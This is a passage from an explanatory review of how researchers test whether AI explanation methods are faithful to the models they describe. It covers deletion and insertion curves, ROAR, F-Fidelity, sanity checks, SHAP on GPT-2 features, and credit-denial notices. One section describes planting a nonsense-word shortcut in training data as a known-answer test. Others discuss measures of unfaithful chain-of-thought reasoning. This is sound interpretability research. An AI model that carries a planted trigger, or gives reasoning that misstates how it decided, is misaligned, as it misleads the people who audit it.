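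Other results were harder to interpret. On pairs of short sentences, the words chosen by attention had a sufficiency of 0.583, worse than the 0.487 for random words. On long articles about medical trials, the words chosen by gradients had a sufficiency of −0.138, meaning the model was more confident when given a fraction of the article than when given all of it. That model performed poorly and had not been trained on fragments.

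### Testing the numbers in an attribution

An attribution also scores how much each feature matters, and several measures test these scores. Shanklin and colleagues give the formulas for the main measures, in which φ_j is the score the explanation assigns to feature j.

A deletion curve shows what happens to the score as someone removes features one after another, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest. If x_k is the input after k removals and L is the total number of removals, the average drop is

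(1 / (L + 1)) · Σ [s(x) − s(x_k)], summed over k = 0, 1, …, L

Removing features in the order of a good ranking makes the model's score fall early, so a high average drop indicates a good ranking. An insertion curve instead adds features to an empty or blurred input.

Faithfulness correlation removes many random sets S of the same size and compares the real drops with the predicted ones:

Corr( s(x) − s(x without S), Σ φ_j for j in S )

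A value of 1 is the best possible.

Infidelity also compares real and predicted changes, but it uses the squared difference between them. If I is the change made to the input, then

Infidelity = average of ( Σ φ_j I_j − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²

Zero is the best possible. The average depends on which changes the tester makes and how often.

Three attributions for the denied applicant show how differently these measures can behave. Removing one feature at a time assigns 0 to A, 0 to B and 0.2 to D. SHAP assigns 0.3 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.2 to D. The unfaithful letter, which swaps the weights, assigns 0.1 to A, 0.1 to B and 0.6 to D.

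| Measure | One at a time (0, 0, 0.2) | SHAP (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) | Swapped letter (0.1, 0.1, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop on the deletion curve | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness correlation, removing one feature | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Faithfulness correlation, removing two features | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Infidelity, removing one feature | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Infidelity, removing A and B together | 0.36 | 0 | 0.16 |

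For the deletion curve, removing features in SHAP's order (A, B, D) takes the score from 0.9 to 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. The drops from the starting score are 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.35. The other two attributions put D first, so both average 0.30, although one of them is badly wrong about the size of D. A random order also averages 0.30. The order A, D, B gives the best insertion curve but the worst deletion curve.

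The correlations reverse depending on whether one or two features are removed. Removing A or B alone seems to have no effect, because either can substitute for the other, but removing both has the largest effect of any pair. The swapped letter gets a perfect 1 in the one-feature test because correlation ignores the size of the numbers and depends only on D being higher than A and B.

Infidelity does take size into account. When one feature is removed at a time, each with equal probability, SHAP predicts drops of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and D. The real drops are 0, 0 and 0.2, so SHAP's infidelity is (0.09 + 0.09 + 0) / 3 = 0.06. Removing A and B together lowers the score by 0.6, as SHAP predicts. The one-at-a-time numbers predict no change, so their infidelity is (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36. The one-feature test is less encouraging, because the swapped letter also scores 0.06. SHAP's errors are 0.3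 on both A and B, while the letter's are 0.4 on D and 0.1 on both A and B, and the squared errors happen to have the same sum.

Sarpong and Commey report a result by Yeh and colleagues, who introduced infidelity: the best attribution for any given mix of changes is the least-squares fit to the resulting drops in the model's output. Suppose a tester removes A, B, D, or A and B together, each a quarter of the time. The best possible attribution is then 0.2 for each feature, with an infidelity of 0.03. The infidelity can't reach zero because no sum of separate contributions can reproduce the model's "or" between A and B. An infidelity above zero can therefore mean either that the explanation is poor or that no attribution can fully describe the model.

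### Inputs the model has never seen

The loan formula gives a sensible score for any combination of features, but a trained model may not. Suppose the bank had trained its model on past applicants who all had the missed payment in both records or in neither. Removing A while leaving B creates an applicant unlike any in the training data. Training never corrected the model's output for such an applicant, so the score, and therefore the comprehensiveness of {A}, could be almost anything.

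The main flaw of perturbation tests is that they give the model unusual inputs, such as a photograph with black patches or a review with half its words missing. If the model's score falls, the model may have lost evidence it relied on, or the score may have dropped just because the input was unusual.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy an image classifier can lose because altered images differ from those it was trained on. Their classifier was right on 76.68% of ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained a new network of the same design on photographs altered in the same way, and it reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information,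 but the original network had not been trained to use it. If a test removes enough pixels without retraining the network, almost any explanation will therefore seem to have identified important ones.

Tabular data have the same problem. In experiments with census records, *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) found that changing each feature independently produced many improbable combinations when the features were strongly correlated. Preserving the correlations helped, but both methods still produced negative values for quantities that cannot be negative. The study rightly warns that an unusual input doesn't prove an explanation wrong, and unusual inputs are necessary for testing how a model handles them.

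### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every photograph, in both the training and the test data.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training photographs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test photographs.

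The new network was trained on damaged photographs, so a fall in accuracy should mean that the missing pixels contained useful information. The lower the accuracy, the better the explanation method. Hooker and colleagues compared every method with a random ranking and a simple edge-detecting filter, neither of which uses the model.

The ROAR experiments covered 18 methods and variants on three image collections, which required 540 modified datasets and five networks trained on each. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random rankings, and often did worse. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph, and guided backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both add noise to the photograph 15 times and combine the 15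 results. SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the results without squaring them, did no better than random.

These results seemed to discredit several popular methods, but a ROAR score comes from newly trained networks, not the one the explanations describe. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the missing pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. *GANMEX* (2020), a study of methods for explaining why a model chose one class over another, however, treats ROAR more as an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

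In a variation on the loan model, the bank's model adds 0.6 for A and ignores B, and these two records of missed payments always agree. A faithful explanation names A. Under ROAR, someone deletes A from every application and trains a new model, which loses no accuracy because it uses B instead, so the faithful explanation looks worthless. Hooker and colleagues knew that duplicated information could cause this. They recommend removing features in stages, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy is gone.

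The same objection applies to their main check on ROAR. They generated data with 16 features. Every feature contained noise shared by all 16 and a little noise of its own, but only four also contained the signal that determined the right answer. They then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve that lacked the signal. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which wrongly suggested that the order was good. With ROAR, accuracy did not fall until all twelve were gone, and they took this as proof that ROAR was right.

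But which result is correct depends on what the test is for. The model was a least-squares fit, which normally gives the twelve features some weight because they contain the shared noise and so help subtract it from the other four. If the model used them, removing them should make its predictions worse. In that case, the test without retraining correctly showed which features the model relied on, while ROAR correctly showed which features in the data were informative about the target.

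### What the shape of a heatmap can do to the score

Retraining also creates a new problem, which Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) explain in *F-Fidelity*. The pattern of missing pixels can itself reveal the answer, so a network can learn to recognise a bird from a bird-shaped hole. An explanation that correctly marked the bird would then get a poor score, because accuracy would stay high after the bird was removed. Rong and colleagues identified this leak in 2022 and designed ROAD, a variant of ROAR, to reduce it.

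Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a different fault that affects both. They blurred heatmaps with two standard filters that had no access to the model. Blurring a heatmap cannot add information about the model, for the same reason that blurring a photograph of a document can't add words to it. If ROAR measured faithfulness, blurring should not systematically improve the scores. Song and colleagues made 81 comparisons for each filter, across three image collections, nine kinds of map and three amounts of removal:

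| Benchmark | Improved by a maximum filter | Improved by a Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

Some of the improvements were small. Grad-CAM, a method whose heatmaps are already coarse, gave inconclusive results.

The likely cause is that a network can easily fill in scattered gaps but not a large one. When a random half of the pixels was removed from photographs of birds, a retrained network reached 71% accuracy, compared with 28% when one random rectangle of the same area was removed, though both removals were chosen without reference to the model. Across the methods tested, the smoothness of the heatmaps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR scores, depending on the dataset and the amount removed.

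This casts some doubt on the original ROAR results, in which SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored best. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the image. Part of the two methods' lead may come from the shape of the removed areas.

Song and colleagues also prove that an explanation with no information about the model can score higher on ROAR than a perfectly faithful one. In a simplified version of their example, a computer tosses two coins, and the right answer is whatever the first coin shows. Some models use the first coin, and others, which are useless, use the second. A faithful explanation marks the coin that the model uses. When that is the second coin, ROAR deletes it, but the new network can still get the answer from the first, so the explanation scores badly. An explanation that always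 marks the first coin scores better, even though it doesn't depend on the model. ROAR can therefore penalise a faithful explanation of a bad model, which is the kind of explanation an auditor most needs. They advise researchers not to rank methods by ROAR alone and to report the smoothness of the heatmaps alongside the scores.

### Making missing features familiar

F-Fidelity avoids training a new network for each explanation. Zheng and colleagues train the original model a little further on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing. The missing parts don't depend on any explanation, so they can't reveal the answer, and one adjusted model can test every method. During the test, the researchers remove a random selection of the highlighted features, and never a larger share of the input than was removed in the extra training.

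To check the measure, the researchers needed explanations whose correct ranking they knew. They took heatmaps from a respected method and replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of each with noise, since more noise should make an explanation worse. They then compared this ranking with the one each measure produced. On their scale for tests that remove important pixels, −1 means the rankings match perfectly and 1 means they are exactly reversed. R-Fidelity is an earlier measure that removes random selections without the extra training.

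| Images and heatmaps | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR put the explanations in almost exactly the wrong order. Leaked answers or failed training, both of which Zheng and colleagues mention, are more likely causes than the one Song and colleagues' finding suggests. Noise does break up a smooth heatmap, but that would push ROAR towards the right order. All four measures got a perfect result when they kept the important pixels and removed the rest. Plain removal also ranked explanations perfectly for a small network that judged the sentiment of short sentences, so unfamiliar inputs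 don't spoil every test.

The check assumes that the original heatmaps were reasonably faithful, because adding noise to a worthless explanation doesn't make it worse. F-Fidelity still tests an adjusted copy of the model people use, although the copy is much closer to that model than a network trained from scratch.

A company could remove that last difference, between the tested model and the released one, by giving the model this training before release. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this with the language model RoBERTa, training it on each task with some of the words hidden. Performance did not fall on any of the 16 datasets tested, and a statistical check confirmed that text with hidden words was no longer unusual for the model. Steerling-8B gets the same benefit from learning to fill in hidden words. However, an outside auditor can't use this approach on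 a model that its developer trained in the ordinary way.

RoBERTa's new training also makes it practical to search directly for the explanation with the best faithfulness score. This is useful if the measure is sound, but otherwise the search will find explanations that score well because of the measure's flaws.

### Comparing real cases instead

It is possible to avoid altered inputs altogether. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, compare cases that actually occur. If a model labels a landscape "savannah" because the photograph "contains a zebra", other photographs with zebras should get the same label. They define two scores:

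- Consistency is the share of cases with the same explanation that also get the same decision.
- Sufficiency, which here has a different meaning from DeYoung and colleagues' measure, is the share of cases to which the explanation applies that get the same decision, even if the model's explanation for them was something else.

Suppose the bank explains a denial by citing the missed payment in the credit file. Everyone with a missed payment scores above the bank's limit of 0.5 and is denied, so sufficiency is 100%. If the bank cites the short job history instead, sufficiency depends on what share of applicants with short job histories have also missed a payment, because those who haven't score 0.3 and get their loans. If a quarter have missed one, sufficiency is 25%.

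The method detects that bad explanation without using invented applicants. But it has the same weakness as fidelity scores. If the two records always agree, an explanation that names A scores 100% even for a model that uses only B.

Consistency can also be high for trivial reasons. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP always has perfect consistency. Its values sum to the output minus a constant, so two cases with the same values must have the same output. The swapped letter also adds up correctly. The scores also need many cases with the same explanation. If every explanation is unique, as it might be for long texts, there is nothing to compare, and Dasgupta and colleagues prove that verification is then impossible.

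### Scrambling the model

If an explanation describes a model, it should change when the model does. Sarpong and Commey describe two checks that Adebayo and colleagues based on this idea in 2018. The first replaces the model's learned parameters with random numbers, either one layer at a time or cumulatively. The second trains a new model on data with shuffled labels, so that a photograph of a dog may be labelled "aeroplane". An explanation method fails either check if its heatmaps look much the same for the original model and the randomised or retrained one.

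The checks are meant to catch explanations that look plausible but don't depend on the model. For example, an edge filter applied to a photograph of a bird draws a neat outline that many people would accept as an explanation of the label "bird", but it would draw the same outline for a network with random weights.

According to Sarpong and Commey, guided backpropagation failed both checks, and deconvolution failed the check with random parameters. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients passed both. Results for the Grad-CAM family were mixed. The failures are a serious problem for anyone who uses these methods to debug a model, since a method that is insensitive to the parameters can hardly reveal faults in them. Yet on one of Hooker and colleagues' datasets, a set of bird photographs, the best ROAR scores came from SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad applied to guided backpropagation.

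Passing is much weaker evidence. Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient. A heatmap of pure noise passes because it is different every time. The swapped letter, which always exchanges the two weights, also passes. If someone scrambles the loan model so that a missed payment adds 0.1 and a short job history adds 0.5, the letter's figure for job history changes from 0.6 to 0.1. The letter passes because this change is large, even though its figures are wrong both before and after.

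A failure isn't always conclusive either. Suppose an applicant whose only feature is D, the short job history, is compared with an applicant who has no features. A and B get 0 whatever the weights are, because neither applicant has them. A picture of the explanation would highlight only D both before and after the scrambling, so someone who compared only the pictures would fail a method that had given the right answer twice. The same can happen with an image of an object on a plain black background, because some methods multiply each pixel's importance by its brightness and so always give black pixels zero. Sarpong and Commey also warn that results depend on the software, the type of network and the data, so a method that passes in one setting should not be assumed to be faithful in others.

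### Planting a known answer

The most direct test is to explain a model whose reasons are already known, such as a transparent model whose workings are hidden from the explanation method. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they trained simple classifiers that used at most ten words for any one review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words.

Testing an explanation method on a model as simple as a weighted sum of ten words gives a clear answer about whether the method is faithful, but such models need explanation least. A method that passes may still fail on a network with billions of parameters.

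Another way to test faithfulness is to design the training data so that a complex model has to rely on particular features. This is difficult because, as Hooker and colleagues' 16-feature example shows, a model may not use every feature that contains the signal.

Researchers can test faithfulness by planting a shortcut that the model can learn. Sarpong and Commey describe a procedure by Bastings and colleagues for models that classify text. A researcher might add a nonsense word to most of the positive film reviews in the training data. After training, the researcher adds the word to negative reviews and checks whether the model now calls them positive. If it does, the model uses the shortcut, and a faithful explanation should rank the word among the most important. The husky classifier was a test of this type, with snow as the shortcut.

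The middle step matters most because it replaces an assumption about the model with an observation. But the result applies only to faults that resemble the planted one. A single nonsense word is easy to highlight, and a method that finds it could still miss a model that treats a review as positive when it is long and mentions an actor's surname. Sarpong and Commey write in their summary of the procedure that the task has to be built to match the fault people are looking for.

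### A known-answer test inside a language model

Recent work has applied these tests to features inside the model. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (October 2026) tested SHAP on internal features of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They obtained the features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites the numbers inside a network as a long list of features. Only a few of these are active at once, and each ideally stands for one recognisable idea. The list for the layer they studied had 32,768 features.

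In one test of faithfulness, researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from features in GPT-2 whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and used SHAP to score each feature's importance to the probe. Then they changed the features in GPT-2 and measured how much this shifted the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word. If SHAP's scores are faithful to GPT-2, changing features with high scores should cause large shifts.

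For the 116 features that were active often enough and mattered to the probe, SHAP's scores correlated only weakly with the size of the shift (0.26 with a linear probe and 0.28 with a small neural network). The scores did not reliably predict whether the shift was towards "wonderful" or "awful" (−0.05 and −0.16). The linear probe's own weights, which need no explanation method, predicted the direction much better (0.41). In repeated tests with samples of 20 features, no relationship remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

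SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a third method based on gradients agreed with one another considerably more, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. However, they shared the same errors, so their agreement was not independent confirmation that their explanations were right.

These figures are hard to interpret because SHAP explained the linear probe, while the experiment measured GPT-2. The probe classified 76% of sentences correctly, so it captured a good deal of the sentiment information, but it may have used features that GPT-2 ignores when it chooses the next word. Low correlations could mean that SHAP misdescribed the probe or that the probe was a poor guide to GPT-2. In either case, the explanations would be of little help in understanding GPT-2.

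Xie and Al-Moubayed also ran a test with a known answer, using 100 pairs of sentences. They created the difference within each pair by either deleting the only word that expressed sentiment or adding a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence. They recorded which internal features changed and checked whether SHAP ranked those above randomly chosen ones. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

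| Edit | SHAP's score for finding the changed features | GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment added | 0.792 | 70% |
| Sentiment deleted | 0.520 | 77% |

SHAP was fairly good at finding additions to the text, but its performance on deletions was close to chance. GPT-2 did respond to the deletions, slightly more often than to the additions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion causes many changes, each too small to detect. An explanation that highlights nothing is therefore poor evidence that the model was unaffected.

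One of their controls, limiting the comparison to active features, is worth copying. At first, SHAP scores calculated for each sentence seemed far better than scores averaged over all sentences, with correlations of 0.41 and −0.27 for the size of the effect in the linear case. But many features that matter on average are inactive in any given sentence, and switching off an inactive feature does nothing. When the comparison included only active features, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.29, and the advantage disappeared. The scores for individual sentences had done better mostly because they reflected which features were active. They kept their advantage on the direction of the effect.

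The study covers one model, one layer and one task, and Xie and Al-Moubayed leave open whether the pattern holds elsewhere. Kimi K3 has more than 20,000 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small. Even a planted answer is only partly known at this level, since the output moved the wrong way in nearly a quarter of the deletions and 30% of the additions. Tests with planted answers are better at ruling methods out than at confirming them, because a method that can't find a word a researcher planted is unlikely to find an unknown fault.

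## Why measures disagree, and how to choose one

Two accepted measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues call such measures rank-non-equivalent. Write e ≻ e′ under F when measure F scores explanation e as more faithful than e′. Measures F and F′ are rank-non-equivalent if, for at least one model, one input and one pair of explanations of the same output,

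e ≻ e′ under F, but e′ ≻ e under F′

In the loan model, for example, sufficiency prefers {A} to {D} and comprehensiveness prefers {D} to {A}.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness all conflict with one another. Their model has four yes/no features, gives a score of 20 when all four are present, and never lowers the score when a feature is added. They compare three attributions, and test each one's two highest features as a rationale:

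| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different explanation first. The attribution 12, 3, 2, 1 perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but features 1 and 2 on their own score only 1 out of 20. A company that had already chosen one of these explanations could find a measure that ranked that explanation first.

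### Tests of the measures

The proof shows that conflicts are possible, but not how often they happen with real models. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) looked for conflicts with statistics that psychologists use to check whether a test is consistent. They trained one image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and scored heatmaps for 10,000 of the photographs. The heatmaps came from four explanation methods, including SHAP, and from an edge detector that ignores the model.

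They first checked whether a measure ranked the methods in the same order for each photograph. On their scale, 1 means the same order every time and 0 means random orders, and researchers often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The best result was 0.48, for a deletion curve. It fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which the curve consistently ranked low. So a method with the best average score could easily be a poor choice for the next photograph.

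A deletion curve can also run backwards, removing the least important pixels first, so that a good ranking keeps the score high for longer. When the researchers replaced pixels with the average colour, one gradient method came first in the forward version and last in the backward one, although the two versions should favour the same methods. The edge detector was among the best in the backward version, even though it doesn't use the model at all. It ranks flat areas of colour as unimportant, and painting over them removes little that the classifier uses.

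Tomsett and colleagues studied a single classifier, and they present their results as proof that measures can be unreliable, not that they always are.

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, tested how often a measure scores a more faithful explanation higher than a less faithful one. They call this rate diagnosticity. No set of explanations is known to be faithful, so they paired explanations from real methods, such as LIME, with random numbers. They used 8,000 pairs for each of the six combinations of three text datasets and two models, BERT and a smaller network.

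| Measure | Preferred the real explanation, BERT | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Monotonicity (does the score rise as more important words return?) | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Correlation between importance and output | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Share of words removed before the decision changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Does removing the top word change the decision? | 8.1% | 10.5% |

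The last measure did so badly because removing one word seldom changes a decision. Both explanations then get the same score, and a tie counts as a failure.

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are also quick to calculate. Even these measures failed to score the real explanation above random numbers about a quarter of the time, and an auditor usually has the harder task of choosing between two explanations that both look sensible. Some of the failures may come from the explanations rather than the measures, since the test assumes that real methods are nearly always more faithful than chance, and Hooker and colleagues found that several were not. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also disagree with each other, which makes the recommendation harder to apply.

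*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) took each word's importance score into account, which raised average diagnosticity from 0.394 to 0.529 for one measure and from 0.349 to 0.462 for another. The improved measures still disagreed about which explanation method was best.

### Models edited to have known reasons

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested measures without random explanations by changing the facts stored in a language model. Suppose one copy of a model is changed to treat Berlin as the capital of France, and another to treat London as the capital. Asked whether Paris is the capital, both answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A good measure, applied to the first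 copy, should score this explanation higher than one that names London.

One study tested seven faithfulness measures for explanations in words, using four tasks and two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. No measure scored significantly above 0.50, the rate expected from guessing, in all eight combinations of task and model. The most reliable one rewords the model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same. It scored above 0.50 in all eight combinations, but significantly so in only five. Another measure replaces the reasoning with dots, and on the fact-checking task it scored 0.824 with one model and 0.280 with the other.

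The lowest scores make the measures look worse than they are. A measure that inserts random words into the question scored 0.000 throughout, but it only labels each explanation faithful or unfaithful, and the formula again counts ties as failures. A zero therefore means that it never rated the right explanation higher than the wrong one, which could happen if it gave both the same label every time. On fact-checking, Zaman and Srivastava found that a yes/no version of the dots measure scored 0.008, while a version with a continuous score reached 0.824.

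The method also depends on the edits working. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the edited model predicted the supposedly faithful explanation better than the other one. It nearly always did for fact-checking, but less than half the time for analogies between capital cities. The study's highest score, 0.939, comes from the analogy task, so it is poor evidence that the measure works.

More recent studies of explanations in words also found disagreement. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two faithfulness measures gave opposite verdicts on 48% of a set of commonsense questions, averaged over four models, which is close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared human labels of models' written reasoning with a measure based on deleting steps. Given one faithful and one unfaithful example, the measure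 scored the faithful one higher only about 35% of the time. This is probably because a model that has really solved a problem can find the answer again after some steps are deleted, which makes it look as if those steps didn't matter. The human labels are an imperfect standard, though, because the people who assign them can't see the computation behind the reasoning either.

Faithfulness measures sometimes agree. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 explanation methods with 17 measures on models that read documents such as forms. It found moderate to strong agreement among several faithfulness measures. It singled out infidelity and monotonicity as unreliable, although a measure called monotonicity had been one of the better ones in Chan and colleagues' tests. Occlusion, the method that did best overall, hides parts of the input and records how the output changes.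 Many faithfulness measures do much the same, so some of the agreement may come from a shared assumption.

### Three possible causes

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three reasons why measures might disagree, and each calls for a different remedy.

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) finds two meanings of faithfulness in research on language models. "Explanatory" faithfulness requires an explanation to reflect how the model decided. "Causal" faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the written reasoning, so an explanation written after the answer can't have it, however accurate it is. More testing would not settle a disagreement between people who use different meanings, because they want to know different things.

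People may instead share an idea that is incomplete. "Near the station", for example, does not specify how to measure distance, so one hotel may be nearer in a straight line and another nearer on foot, with both measured correctly. A traveller with heavy bags needs the walking distance.

Measures may also disagree because they are noisy, even when everyone agrees on what to measure, and the remedy is then a better test. Tomsett and colleagues erased pixels in two ways, replacing them with the average colour or with random colours, and the resulting scores correlated at only 0.57 to 0.77. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) identifies another source of error: a test may remove more information for one explanation method than for another and so penalise it unfairly.

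### What a measure takes an explanation to claim

Shanklin and colleagues argue that incompleteness best explains the disagreement. They rewrite each measure as three choices:

- which altered inputs to compare with the original (ν)
- how to assess the model's response to each one (ℓ)
- how to combine the assessments into one score (𝒜)

The faithfulness of an explanation e is then 𝒜[ℓ(ω)], for comparisons ω drawn from ν. For infidelity, ν is a range of changes to the input, ℓ is minus the squared gap between the predicted and the real change in the score, and 𝒜 is the average. With the minus sign, a higher value of 𝒜[ℓ(ω)] means a more faithful explanation.

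They rewrote eight measures this way and sorted them into three groups. Measures of correspondence test an attribution as a prediction about the model's scores. Measures of dependence test whether the highlighted features are necessary for the output, and the remaining measures test whether those features are enough to support it. The two "prediction gap" measures come from the OpenXAI toolkit.

| Group | Measure | Altered inputs | What counts in the explanation's favour | Combined by |
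|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | A chosen range of changes | Correct predictions of the change in score | Average |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features removed, all the same size | Bigger attributions go with bigger drops | Correlation |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | Highlighted features removed | A big drop | One comparison |
| Dependence | Deletion curve | Top features altered in order | Early, big drops | Average |
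| Dependence | Prediction gap, important features | Top features disturbed | A big change in either direction | Average |
| Retained support | Sufficiency | Only highlighted features kept | A score that stays high | One comparison |
| Retained support | Insertion curve | Top features restored in order | An early recovery | Average |
| Retained support | Prediction gap, unimportant features | All other features disturbed | Little change | Average |

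All eight measures judge an explanation using the model's scores for the original input and for altered versions of it, but they test different claims. Each measure's rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the measure itself does. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the measures define different quantities, rather than capturing a single quantity more or less accurately.

They also argue, as discussed with the triangle graph, that highlighted features can't be accurate because they don't make a definite claim. This argument doesn't depend on the table. For the denied applicant in the loan model, {A} is right if it means that A is enough for a denial, but wrong if it means that the denial depends on A. Jacovi and Goldberg's aligned faithfulness was an earlier attempt to solve this problem by judging an explanation by what its readers take it to mean.

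### How far the argument goes

The example of {A} is convincing, and better measurement could not decide between its two readings. The table is weaker evidence, because the scheme admits only measures that compare a fixed model's scores for different inputs. It leaves out tests that scramble the model's parameters, as well as ROAR, which retrains the model. The eight measures therefore share a standard partly because of how Shanklin and colleagues selected them.

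People could still disagree about that standard. Suppose the bank replaced its formula with a stored list of eight scores, one for each possible applicant. Every measure in the table would give the same results. But according to the letter, a missed payment "added 0.6", and the new system doesn't add anything. The letter would now be unfaithful if faithfulness concerns internal computation, but not if it concerns behaviour. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that rival meanings are possible, and limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales for prediction models.

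Noise also remains a problem, because a measure that often scores random numbers above actual explanations isn't much use even if it tests the right claim. Shanklin and colleagues also leave open whether some choices, such as what to put in place of a removed feature, are part of the claim being tested or part of the measure.

If we accept that faithfulness is incomplete, a company with a bad score can always say that it meant its explanation to claim something else. The claim must therefore follow from the explanation's purpose, and the company should state it before anyone calculates a score.

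### A bank's procedure for choosing reasons

Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on the notices that US lenders must send when they deny credit, which have to give the principal reasons accurately. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a way to choose those reasons. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the procedure. It applies to a model that predicts the probability of default and denies any applicant above a threshold:

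1. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
2. Calculate the gap between the applicant's score and the reference profile's score. Both scores are log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of default.
3. Divide the gap among the factors with the Shapley calculation used earlier for the loan model, starting from the reference profile.
4. Give the factors with the largest shares as the reasons.

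Nair and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a neural network trained on simulated data for 50,000 customers. The threshold for denial is a default risk of 25%. The reference profile has a risk of 1.6%, and one denied applicant has a risk of 29.4%, a gap of 3.24 in log-odds. The applicant's short credit history accounts for 59% of the gap and recent credit enquiries for 36%, so these are the two reasons for the denial.

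Those percentages come from a version that treats closely related features as one factor, and this grouping can change which reasons the notice gives. For a second applicant, whose risk was 85.8%, the largest shares without grouping were 31% for the number of accounts at least 30 days overdue, 29% for the amount overdue, and 27% for credit history. A notice with two reasons would have reported the same problem twice. With grouping, overdue accounts had 76% and credit history 30%, with small negative shares for other factors, so the notice would list both.

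*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) explains that grouping loses detail. If a lender groups everything about revolving credit, an applicant who sees a large share for the group can't tell whether the trouble was high use of the credit, a high balance or a low limit. The shares still add up exactly to the gap, but this doesn't show that the lender chose a suitable reference or named the right field.

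### Which of the bank's choices are justified

Shanklin and colleagues show that choosing the largest shares is equivalent to choosing the notice that does best on a version of faithfulness correlation. This measure replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values and checks whether the score falls further when more of the named reasons are in the group. Because the bank's procedure always gets the best possible result on this measure, the measure can't serve as an independent check, but it does show which choices need justifying. Shanklin and colleagues examine two of them, the reference profile and the way of dividing joint effects.

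A reference profile close to the threshold suits the notice better, because the notice explains why the bank denied the application instead of approving it, and is partly meant to show applicants where they fell short. The official interpretation of Regulation B also lists comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score as one acceptable method. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their demonstration uses one that is far safer than the bank requires.

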